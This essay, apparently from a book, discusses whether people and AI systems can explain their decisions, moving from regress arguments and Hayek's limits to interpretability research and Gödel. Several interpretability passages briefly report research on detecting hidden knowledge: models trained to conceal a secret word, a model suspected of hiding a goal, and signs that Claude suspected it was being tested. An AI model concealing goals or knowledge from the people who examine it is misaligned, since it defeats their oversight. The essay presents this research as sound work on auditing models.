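In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of explanation because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify decisions by citing reasons. A loan officer might cite an applicant's debts, for example, without being asked to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should also cite reasons, and that it is usually excessive to demand details of an algorithm's internal workings.

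The stockings and the swapped photographs support their claim about people. After training, GPT-4o also reported its weights about as well as people do. But "the human standard" varies with the kind of influence, because people are good at reporting the weight they give to features in front of them and poor at noticing influences that seem irrelevant. A regulator who asked a model only for the kind of reasons people give would therefore miss influences like the professor's hint. Explanations in terms of income and debt are still the ones an applicant can use, but the evidence suggests they should be tested before anyone relies on them, whether they come from a person or a model.

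Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), arguing that in some situations, including some in automated transport, algorithms should be more transparent than people. One practical reason to agree, based on the experiments, is that a model is much easier to test. A bank can submit the same application to a model 1,000 times with one fact changed, while a loan officer would remember it by the second attempt. Another reason is scale. If one model decides for every branch, a hidden influence affects every applicant, whereas the quirks of different officers may partly cancel out. They won't always cancel out, because people can share a bias, as most of the shoppers did when they were drawn to the same end of the table.

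A bank can meet a higher standard even if the model's reports about its own decisions don't improve. It can change the model's inputs and see whether its decisions change, and it can use the model's reports as suggestions about which inputs to change.

Uwe Peters, in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), raises a different objection to treating people and algorithms alike. When people give reasons for a decision, they often later behave in ways that confirm those reasons. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because his manner put her off, but says it was because his debts were above £40,000. Her colleagues now expect her to refuse the next applicant with debts of £45,000, and she may do so to be consistent. Her explanation would then predict her later decisions fairly well, even though it was false about the first one. Peters argues that systems which explain algorithms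 have no such effect on what the algorithms do.

Choice-blindness research offers some support for this claim as it applies to people. In the Singapore experiment, people who had to explain a choice then shifted their preferences towards the face they believed they had chosen, even when a swap had misled them. The shift lasted minutes, but not days or weeks. A public commitment at work might last longer because colleagues would remember it, but the experiment provides no evidence of that.

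Peters is right about models like the loan network. If the bank explains a refusal with the three-line rule list, the network's weights stay the same, and it will go on lending to applicants whom the list would refuse. Peters is less clearly right about language models. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Suppressing the concepts the training had introduced largely reversed the improvement. So what a model is disposed to say about its conduct can affect that conduct. But engineers produced this change by adjusting the model's weights; the model did not give a reason and then keep to it. A model that explains a refusal to one customer normally carries nothing from that conversation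 into the next, unless its developers store the explanation and supply it again.

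## Whether every explanation needs a further explanation

A bank that cannot rely on a model's reports about itself could train a second model to explain the first. An auditor might then ask how the second model works, and a third would raise the same question. Philosophers call a series in which each step requires another of the same kind a regress. They had noticed two others in human reasoning long before anyone trained a neural network. One begins if a person needs a further rule to apply each rule, and the other if she has to think before doing anything intelligently.

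### A rule for applying a rule

To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that a case falls under it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant pointed out that a second rule for recognising such cases would not remove the need for judgement, because someone would have to recognise when the second rule applied. He concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. Kant wrote that a doctor may know many excellent medical rules and still misapply them, either because the doctor lacks this talent or has not practised on enough real cases.

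The logician and children's author Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a similar regress in the simplest logical argument. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Nobody has yet written down that Z follows from A, B and C together, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D and asks him to write down E. Months later they have reached the thousand-and-first step.

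Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. This is right, but stating a rule of inference is not enough if the reader treats it as one more premise, because at some point she has to draw the conclusion.

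A series of explanations can end in a physical mechanism, as a computer shows. MYCIN stored its medical rules as data, and a separate program applied them. Without that program, the rules would have done nothing, even if they had included the line "if a rule's conditions hold, draw its conclusion", because nothing would have applied that line either. The program worked because a processor ran it, and a processor needs no further rule for carrying out an instruction because its circuits turn certain voltages into others.

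Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a comparable answer for people in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a builder's assistant who uses a table of written signs and pictures of building stones, reading straight across from each sign to its picture. Someone could add arrows to show how to read the table, but the assistant might then need instructions for reading the arrows. Wittgenstein did not think the table was incomplete without them. He held that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. On his account, an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding, so the table needs no arrows if nobody misunderstands it, even though somebody could.

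The assistant's training stops the regress because it has given him a way of reacting rather than another rule to consult. It does not settle whether his way of reading the table is correct, which is the question Kripke's sceptic raised.

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch drew a stronger conclusion from Carroll's dialogue. He argued that learning to infer is learning to do something, so no set of explicit precepts can sum up a human activity. The premise is convincing, but the conclusion does not follow. Column addition is also something people do, and a few lines can state exactly how to do it. Carroll's regress shows that rules cannot guide a person unless something other than a rule makes her apply them. It leaves open whether a finite list of rules could fit everything she decides.

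### Thinking before acting

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means first thinking about the right rules and then following them. Suppose a loan officer reflects on the bank's principles before each decision. She can do this badly too, for example by dwelling on a principle that is irrelevant to the applicant. If every intelligent act required earlier thought, she would have to think about how to reflect, and before that about how to think about reflecting, and so on, so she would never get to the decision. Ryle concluded that a person's intelligence lies in how they act, such as whether they notice mistakes and adapt to unusual cases. He called this "knowing how" and distinguished it from knowing facts.

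In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that the argument needs two premises that are not both true. The first is that whenever someone does something, she uses knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whenever she uses knowledge of a fact, she contemplates that fact. People digest food without knowing how, so the first premise can hold only for intentional actions. The second is false if contemplating is an intentional action, because a man leaving a room uses his knowledge that turning the knob will open the door without stopping to consider it. If "contemplating" covers whatever happens automatically in his case, it is not an intentional action, so the first premise no longer applies to it and the series ends after one step.

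According to Stanley and Williamson, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of a particular way of riding that it is a way for her to ride. She must also think of it in a practical manner, which a spectator with the same information might be unable to do. Critics have replied that this practical manner is just the ability Ryle was talking about. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a fact of the form "*this* is how to do it" may be one that nobody can write out, so their account gives little help to an engineer who wants a cyclist's rules.

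Ryle's regress also does not rule out unconscious rules. In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by reading a pamphlet of instructions. Fodor argued that this picture avoids the regress if the instructions divide the task into operations so elementary that the nervous system performs them without further instructions, much as a computer processor performs its basic operations. So Ryle's argument defeats the claim that skilled people always consult their rules before acting, but not the claim that rules guide them.

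### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

A learned explainer avoids both difficulties because it can produce explanations even if nobody understands how, but the worry is whether to believe them. Conscious Entities' *Explaining to humans*, a blog post about work at Google, presents this as a dilemma. If engineers train the explainer, nobody will understand it either, but to write it by hand they would seem to need to understand the network already.

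The second half of the dilemma is too pessimistic. Craven and Shavlik wrote TREPAN by hand without understanding the networks it imitates. But it is hard to write a program by hand that describes the workings of a language model in words, so researchers have increasingly trained models to do this.

An early example is Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a study from OpenAI. They used GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to describe individual hidden units, or neurons, in the much older GPT-2. For each neuron, the method had three steps:

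1. GPT-4 receives passages of text marked with how active the neuron was at each word, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 receives only this description and some text, and guesses how active the neuron will be at each word.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the guesses and the neuron's real activity. This is the description's score.

Suppose the table shows a neuron's responses to six words, on a scale from 0 to 10, and two descriptions of the neuron lead to different guesses about those responses.

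| Word | Real activity | Guess from "metals" | Guess from "precious metals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| silver | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| iron | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| song | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description "metals" scores 0.77, and "precious metals" scores 0.99. A third, "materials for medals", would produce the same guesses as "precious metals", and so the same score, unless the text included "bronze".

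OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote better descriptions when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its drafts, but it still did worse than people. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, or to something for which people have no word.

A high score also doesn't measure a neuron's effects. The researchers pointed out that a neuron active at full stops might prepare the model to capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's descriptions through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron was active for all the texts that mentioned the described concept and for no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity changed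 how the model handled that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

### Checking an explanation without explaining the explainer

These tests revealed faults in GPT-4's descriptions without any explanation of how GPT-4 works. Likewise, anyone can check a stranger's claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the stranger found them.

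An explanation of a loan decision can also be checked without understanding what produced it. Suppose an explainer that nobody understands produces the rule "the network lends to anyone with an income of 80 or more and a debt of 40 or less". The bank can draw 300 applicants at random from those the rule covers and run the network on each. If the network would refuse more than one such applicant in a hundred, the chance of seeing no refusals is below 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no refusals is therefore good evidence for the rule, at least for applicants like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the network uses the rule, or that the explainer's next answer will be correct.

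Testing is even more useful for exposing faults. *Explaining to humans* reports that Been Kim, a Google researcher, wanted her explainer to identify unreliable systems rather than certify reliable ones. An explainer would do this if it showed that a classifier relied on snow to identify wolves.

### Putting internal states into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They used about a million training examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was favourable or which words came next. They then tested one of these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text the models were processing. The oracle named it in 21 per cent of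 cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the models.

The researchers could score these answers because someone had planted the secret. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles' answers are often wrong, don't indicate uncertainty, and don't show how they were reached. Someone with an ordinary model and no known answers to check against would not know which answers to believe.

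Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a check that needs no answer key. They trained two models together at Anthropic. The first, a verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer of Claude at one word and writes a description. The second, a reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. The score is

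1 − (reconstructor's squared error / squared error from always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstructor's error is 30, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers prevented this by first training the system on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for departing from the style of those summaries. The finished descriptions still made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too erratic to use for identifying which claims were true.

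Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry'; the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would lower the score only if the new wording changed the numbers the reconstructor produced. A description can therefore identify an internal state correctly and still be wrong about what the state does.

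Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another case, a model had answered an English message in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Such evidence supports particular descriptions independently of the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld object that it is hardest to get where people most want it, for instance when they suspect a model of hiding a goal that nobody planted.

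Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score improves. They trained similar systems on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 rounds. In the first 100 rounds, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a passage of prose was written and which technique the model had used on a maths problem. Even so, Qwen3-8B could usually date a passage better from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model could not otherwise report.

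Testing the descriptions can restart the regress, because researchers often use another language model to grade them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to decide whether a description implied that Claude suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. They could check the grader this way without explaining it, as long as people were able to do a sample of its work.

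### Explaining an explanation until nothing changes

La Malfa, Vadillo and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Explainability*, use a regress as a test. They start from the idea that a good explanation should survive a further "why?", and apply an explainer to its own output again and again. For a model f and an input x, let ε(x; f) be the explainer's output, which must be something the model can take as input, such as a photograph with some areas blanked out. The series is

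x₀ = x, x₁ = ε(x₀; f), x₂ = ε(x₁; f), and so on.

It has reached a fixed point x* when another application changes nothing:

ε(x*; f) = x*.

The bank in the earlier example gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for a repaid loan and 1 for a guarantor, and lends to anyone with at least 5. An explainer could keep every fact that contributes at least the average number of points and set the others to zero. For an applicant with all four facts, the average is 2.

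| Applications | Facts left | Points | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | job, home, repaid loan, guarantor | 8 | 2 | lend |
| 1 | job, home, repaid loan | 7 | 2.33 | lend |
| 2 | job | 3 | 3 | refuse |
| 3 | job | 3 | 3 | refuse |

The explanation stops changing once only her job is left, but the bank would refuse someone with only a job. An explainer that keeps every fact contributing at least a quarter of the total would drop the guarantor and then stop, leaving 7 points, which is enough for the loan. La Malfa and colleagues therefore also check whether a chosen property, such as the original decision, holds at every step. If it does, it will hold however often anyone reapplies the explainer. An explainer that only removes facts always reaches a fixed point, because it eventually runs out of facts to remove.

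They tried the explainers LIME, SHAP and LRP on a network that classifies images. LRP traces a decision back through the network's layers. The table gives the average share of the image left at the fixed point, followed by how often the network still gave its original answer.

| Explainer | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2% left, 15% survived | 0.3% left, 12% survived | 30% left, 36% survived |
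| SHAP | 13% left, 30% survived | 7% left, 22% survived | 13% left, 52% survived |
| LRP | 99% left, 97% survived | 67% left, 67% survived | 31% left, 26% survived |

LRP's success with digits is unimpressive because it removed almost nothing. The low figures for LIME and SHAP are also hard to interpret, because the network had never been trained on images with most of their pixels set to zero, and the blank areas may have affected its output. Three other ways of filling those areas did not raise LRP's survival rate on photographs above 26 per cent.

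Prototype models explain a classification by showing the stored example, or prototype, that the input most resembles. That prototype can then be explained by the prototype it most resembles, and so on. Because the number of prototypes is finite, the series must end in a prototype that most resembles itself or in a loop, as when A leads to B and B back to A. A prototype can fail to match itself because these models store it as a list of numbers, and turning the numbers into an image and back can change them. On handwritten digits, every prototype most resembled itself in two models with ten prototypes each. With 100 prototypes, 75 per cent did in one model and 18 per cent in the other.

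A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features and then rebuilds the activations from them. La Malfa and colleagues repeatedly fed an autoencoder's output back into it. The output always settled at a fixed point, but when they put it into Llama-3.3-70B in place of the original activations, the model's accuracy fell from 64 per cent to zero on numerical questions and from 26 to 2 per cent on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions it fell only from 97 to 93 per cent. (The paper's text assigns the 93 per cent to numerical questions, but its results table does not.) Even there, the features active at the fixed point overlapped by only about 0.2 per cent with those active after the first pass, so the explanation had changed almost entirely.

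### Why a stable explanation may be false

Stability alone is easy to achieve. An explainer that returns the whole input unchanged is at a fixed point immediately, but it has explained nothing. Another explainer that answers "her debt is above 40" for every applicant reaches a fixed point after giving that answer, but it is wrong about every decision because the loan network has no such limit on debt.

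Requiring the decision to stay the same when some facts are set to zero excludes some bad explanations, but not all. An unchanged decision shows that the remaining facts are enough when the others are zero. The network may have relied on different facts when all of them were present, just as a loan applicant with a job, a home and a previous loan repaid has more than one set of facts that would get her approved.

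Repeating the process also doesn't explain the explainer. Each round describes what the model does with a reduced input, without showing why SHAP kept one patch of a photograph and dropped another. La Malfa and colleagues define a fixed point for explainers that write in ordinary language, but leave open when one exists. Even if such an explainer repeated itself word for word, its explanation would still have to pass a test against the model it described.

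## Whether a system can explain itself completely

A series of explainers could also end if one of them explained itself, but Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that "no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind". He concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

Hayek thought a brain could learn the principle on which it works, but could never use that principle to work out in detail what it would do. He called the first an explanation of the principle and the second an explanation of the detail. People can likewise know how waves form on water without being able to predict the shape of the next wave at a particular spot in the ocean. That limit is practical, because there are too many variables to measure, but Hayek thought the brain's limit in explaining itself was absolute.

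### Hayek's counting argument

Hayek treated explaining as a kind of classifying. A mind explains something by building a model of it, which requires the mind to respond differently to things that differ. He then compared the complexity of the classifier with that of the things it classifies.

Take the bank that gives points for four yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it, so each applicant has a complexity of 4. An apparatus that responds differently to every kind of applicant needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 responses, so its complexity is 16. For n facts, the number is 2<sup>n</sup>. (Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego*, a Polish study of the limits of scientific explanation, gives Hayek's figure as 2<sup>n+1</sup>, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

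Explaining the classifying apparatus would take something even more complex. If a bank sorts applicants into 16 kinds and either lends to or refuses each kind, there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible lending policies. A device that classified these policies would need a different response to each. Hayek concluded that an explainer must be more complex than what it explains, so no system can fully explain itself.

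He also gave the example of a calculator whose highest number is 999,999,999. About 500 million different pairs of numbers add up to that total, and about as many add up to the number below it, so the calculator can do far more sums than it can count. Similarly, a single-digit calculator can add 30 different pairs of numbers without exceeding 9, but it cannot display the number 30. It could show a 3 and then a 0, though, so the limit applies only to what it can display at one time.

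In the counting step, Hayek used different measures for the two sides, counting an applicant's properties but an apparatus's responses. An apparatus with four switches, each up or down, has 16 settings, which is enough to register every kind of applicant. If we compare the number of switches with the number of properties, the apparatus and the applicant are equally complex.

Hayek's conclusion depends on the premise that an explainer must be able to respond differently to every possible object of the same kind as the one it explains. A device that had to tell all 65,536 policies apart would need 16 switches. But a bank explaining its own policy has to describe only that one, and the description may be as short as "lend to anyone with at least 5 points". Hayek asked for more because a good model has to show how things would behave in other circumstances, but a short formula can cover many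 circumstances, as the points rule does for all 16 kinds of applicant.

A narrower version of his claim is correct. No one can hold in one part of her brain a full record of whatever state her whole brain is in. Suppose a device has ten switches and uses four of them to record the settings of all ten. The ten switches have 1,024 possible settings and the four have only 16, so many different states must share a record. Similarly, part of a brain has fewer possible states than the whole. A person might still be able to state the rules by which her brain changes from one state to the next.

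Gorazda accepts Hayek's argument provided that the mind works by computation and a full explanation must be able to supply any amount of detail. He doubts that anyone needs such an explanation, because people usually want explanations that answer particular questions. Hayek allowed that people might use their knowledge of the principle to build a machine that reproduces the brain's behaviour and predicts what it will do. His limit therefore applies to a brain working without such help, whereas researchers who study neural networks use computers throughout.

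### Programs that contain their own description

Some very short programs contain a complete description of themselves. Here is one in English:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after W. V. Quine, who studied sentences of this kind. A quine uses the same words twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy, so it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The quoted part describes only the first half, and the program produces the second half by adding quotation marks.

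A program can do more with its description than print it. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable procedure f that takes a program's text and an input x, there is a program e that does the following:

running e on x gives f(e, x).

In other words, a programmer can include the step "obtain your own text" in any program and then use that text in further calculations. This is Kleene's recursion theorem. A small change to the previous example illustrates it:

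*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, and count the words: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, and count the words:"*

The quoted phrase has 14 words and the instruction contains it twice, so a person who follows the instruction gets 28, which is the number of words in the whole instruction.

A lending program could use the same method to give a refused applicant useful information. Suppose the program contains the loan network, which refuses the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 35. The program can run a copy of itself with incomes of 61, 62 and so on, and report that it would have lent to her at 68. The copy must decide only on the loan, because if it also explained its decision, it would start further copies. The report is true, and the program has produced it about itself without help from a larger system.

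Hayek's argument was about the capacity that an explainer needs, and these programs show that a system can have room for a full description of itself. But Hayek could rightly object that printing a text does not explain it. Whether a system understands its description depends on what it can do with it besides print it. Someone who knew no English could copy out the first instruction correctly by following a demonstration. Similarly, a language model given the file of its own weights would have the same complete description that researchers have, and would still have to find out what the billions of numbers do.

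### Predicting one's own next act

A system with a full description of itself cannot always predict what it will do next. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that someone can write a lending program that computes its own decision about an applicant and then makes the opposite decision. If the program ever reached a decision, that decision would be the opposite of itself, so the program must run forever. In practice, it would run a copy of itself to compute the decision, the copy would run another copy, and none would finish.

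A program that runs a complete copy of itself never finishes, whether it is designed to agree with the copy or contradict it. A loan clerk who follows the three-line list can predict her next decision by applying the list to the applicant, but when she finishes, she has already made the decision.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay raised a related difficulty in the 1960s about telling people what they will do. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and correctly works out that she will have porridge for breakfast. If he tells her, he changes her brain, and his prediction was based on its state before he spoke. He could try to revise the prediction to allow for the effect of telling her, but the revised prediction might affect her differently, and he would have to allow for that too.

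Whether he can succeed depends on how she reacts. If she can choose only porridge or toast, there are four possibilities.

| The woman | Told "porridge", she has | Told "toast", she has | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on porridge | porridge | porridge | "porridge" |
| Set on toast | toast | toast | "toast" |
| Obliging | porridge | toast | either |
| Contrary | toast | porridge | neither |

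Only the contrary woman makes a correct announcement impossible. The scientist can still predict her breakfast if he keeps the prediction to himself or seals it in an envelope.

When the prediction is a quantity, there is often a value that remains correct after people hear it. Suppose some voters react against a pollster's forecast, so that a candidate forecast to get x per cent of the vote gets 60 − 0.2x per cent. A forecast of 60 would give her 48, and a forecast of 48 would give her 50.4, but a forecast of 50 would be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists whenever small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the vote.

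MacKay thought his argument showed that a choice remains open for the person making it, even if an onlooker can predict it. The argument does show that the onlooker may be unable to give her a prediction she would be right to accept as already settled, but not that her choice breaks any law of behaviour, since the contrary woman follows a very simple one.

In an article on free will, Takács makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot predict itself, an idea she traces to Karl Popper's papers of 1950, and that scientific determinism therefore contradicts itself. But a man who has had porridge every morning for 20 years can correctly predict tonight that he will have it tomorrow. The example of the contrary woman shows that no one can announce a correct prediction to every possible listener. That can be true even if every listener's behaviour is determined.

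The loan network's only inputs are an income and a debt, so nobody can give it a prediction of its own output, and MacKay's difficulty does not arise. A researcher can put a prediction in a language model's instructions, and this may change the model's answer, as the hint about a Stanford professor did. But the researcher can try each possible prediction on a fresh copy of the model and see which ones come true. MacKay's scientist could not do this with a person.

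### Rice's theorem

The proof of a general limit on explaining programs also relies on the contrary program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour. The proof covers any property that concerns which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided some programs have it and others lack it. "Refuses every applicant" is such a property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting the lines.

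To see why, suppose someone claims to have a checker that reads any lending program and correctly answers whether it refuses every applicant. A critic writes a program that does the following:

1. Obtain your own text, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. Run the checker on it.
3. If the checker answers that you refuse everyone, lend to everyone. Otherwise, refuse everyone.

Any answer the checker gives about this program is wrong, and never answering is also a failure. The same method works against a checker for any other property of behaviour.

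Rice's theorem shows that no single method can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program, including programs written to defeat that method. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason why nobody can fully explain a neural network, but it does not show that any particular program's behaviour is impossible to establish. A method that fails on some programs might still be right about every lending program that a bank would ever use.

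The loan network also does a fixed number of sums and stops, so it cannot run forever, as the programs in these proofs can. If incomes range from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, both in whole thousands, there are 5,151 possible applicants. A bank can run the network on all of them and find out with certainty whether the network's behaviour has a given property.

For larger networks, this method works in principle but takes far too much computation to use. A network that reads handwritten digits from a grid of 28 by 28 black or white squares has 2<sup>784</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. As with the problems that Barceló and colleagues studied, the obstacle is the amount of computation, and a cleverer method can sometimes reduce it. The two-line version of the loan network, for example, settles questions about every income and debt without testing any of them. Rice's theorem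 applies when engineers connect a language model to memory that can grow without limit and let it run for as long as it likes. The model can then carry out any program, and no method can answer every question about what such systems will do.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Hayek sometimes compared his limit on self-explanation with the theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, Van Den Hauwe (2011) considers the connection an analogy or a metaphor. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's work more directly, to argue that the human mind does not follow any fixed set of rules.

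Gödel's first theorem concerns formal systems. A formal system has a list of starting statements and exact rules for deriving others, which a machine could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. (*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that Gödel's original version assumed a stronger condition called ω-consistency. Later versions need only consistency.)

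Gödel found a way to represent proofs by numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, which amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which is the denial of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

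Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built the following argument on this result:

1. Suppose some machine can establish exactly the same truths of arithmetic as a human mathematician.
2. The machine works by fixed rules, so the statements it can establish are the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot establish its own G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
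5. So she can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

If an engineer added G to the machine's starting statements, the result would be a new machine with a new unprovable statement, which the mathematician could also see is true. Lucas thought the same would happen if the engineer programmed the machine to keep adding such statements automatically, because the mathematician could apply Gödel's method to the enlarged machine.

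Turing had already pointed out that a person who wins in this way has defeated only one machine, and that some other machine could also give the right answer. Lucas replied that one difference is enough, because he wanted to show that minds differ from machines, not that minds are better. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

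The standard reply concerns step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. A machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But the system in Lucas's argument is supposed to capture everything a mathematician could ever establish. It might have millions of rules, and nobody knows how to show that such a system is consistent.

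In response to this objection, Lucas agreed that a mathematician could not prove her consistency within the system, but thought she could give good informal arguments for it from outside. But the machine was supposed to match everything she can establish, including what she establishes by informal argument. If the machine proved its own consistency, Gödel's second theorem would imply that it was inconsistent. A defender of the machine can therefore say that the mathematician believes she is consistent but has not established it. To reply that she has established it, Lucas would have to assume that she is not a machine.

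The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including 0 = 1, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. He regarded human inconsistencies as mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. But a contradiction can remain hidden for years. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the system Frege had spent much of his career building. Until then Frege had not been asserting absurdities, because he had never come across the derivation that led to them. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports that Turing also saw giving up consistency as the obvious way around Gödel's theorem.

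In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas tried to shift the burden of proof to anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind. He said they must vouch for the machine's consistency, or the model "fails at the first examination". This demand is reasonable for someone who claims to have found the right machine. But a person can believe that some machine matches a mathematician without being able to identify it, just as someone can believe that a murder has a culprit before the police have a suspect.

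*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the statement in Gödel's second theorem demands more than consistency requires. On its account, arithmetic can verify that its actual derivations are free of contradiction, so machines do not have the blind spot that Lucas and Penrose attributed to them. The paper accepts that a machine still cannot prove the usual statement of its consistency, so Gödel's theorems remain true even if the paper is right. The dispute is about whether that unprovable statement expresses what people mean by consistency.

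Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any machine or there are true statements of arithmetic that nobody can prove. He believed the first, but did not claim that his theorem proved it. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by a method that anyone could know to be sound. Someone who thinks that mathematicians are machines can accept this, because mathematicians might follow fixed rules that are too long to write out, or whose soundness nobody could confirm even if they were written out.

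That possibility resembles the view that decisions follow regularities nobody can state, but Gödel's theorem gives no evidence for that view. The theorem also has little bearing on most decisions, because it concerns statements about an endless series of numbers. A finite table could list every verdict of the judge who looks at 20 yes-or-no facts.
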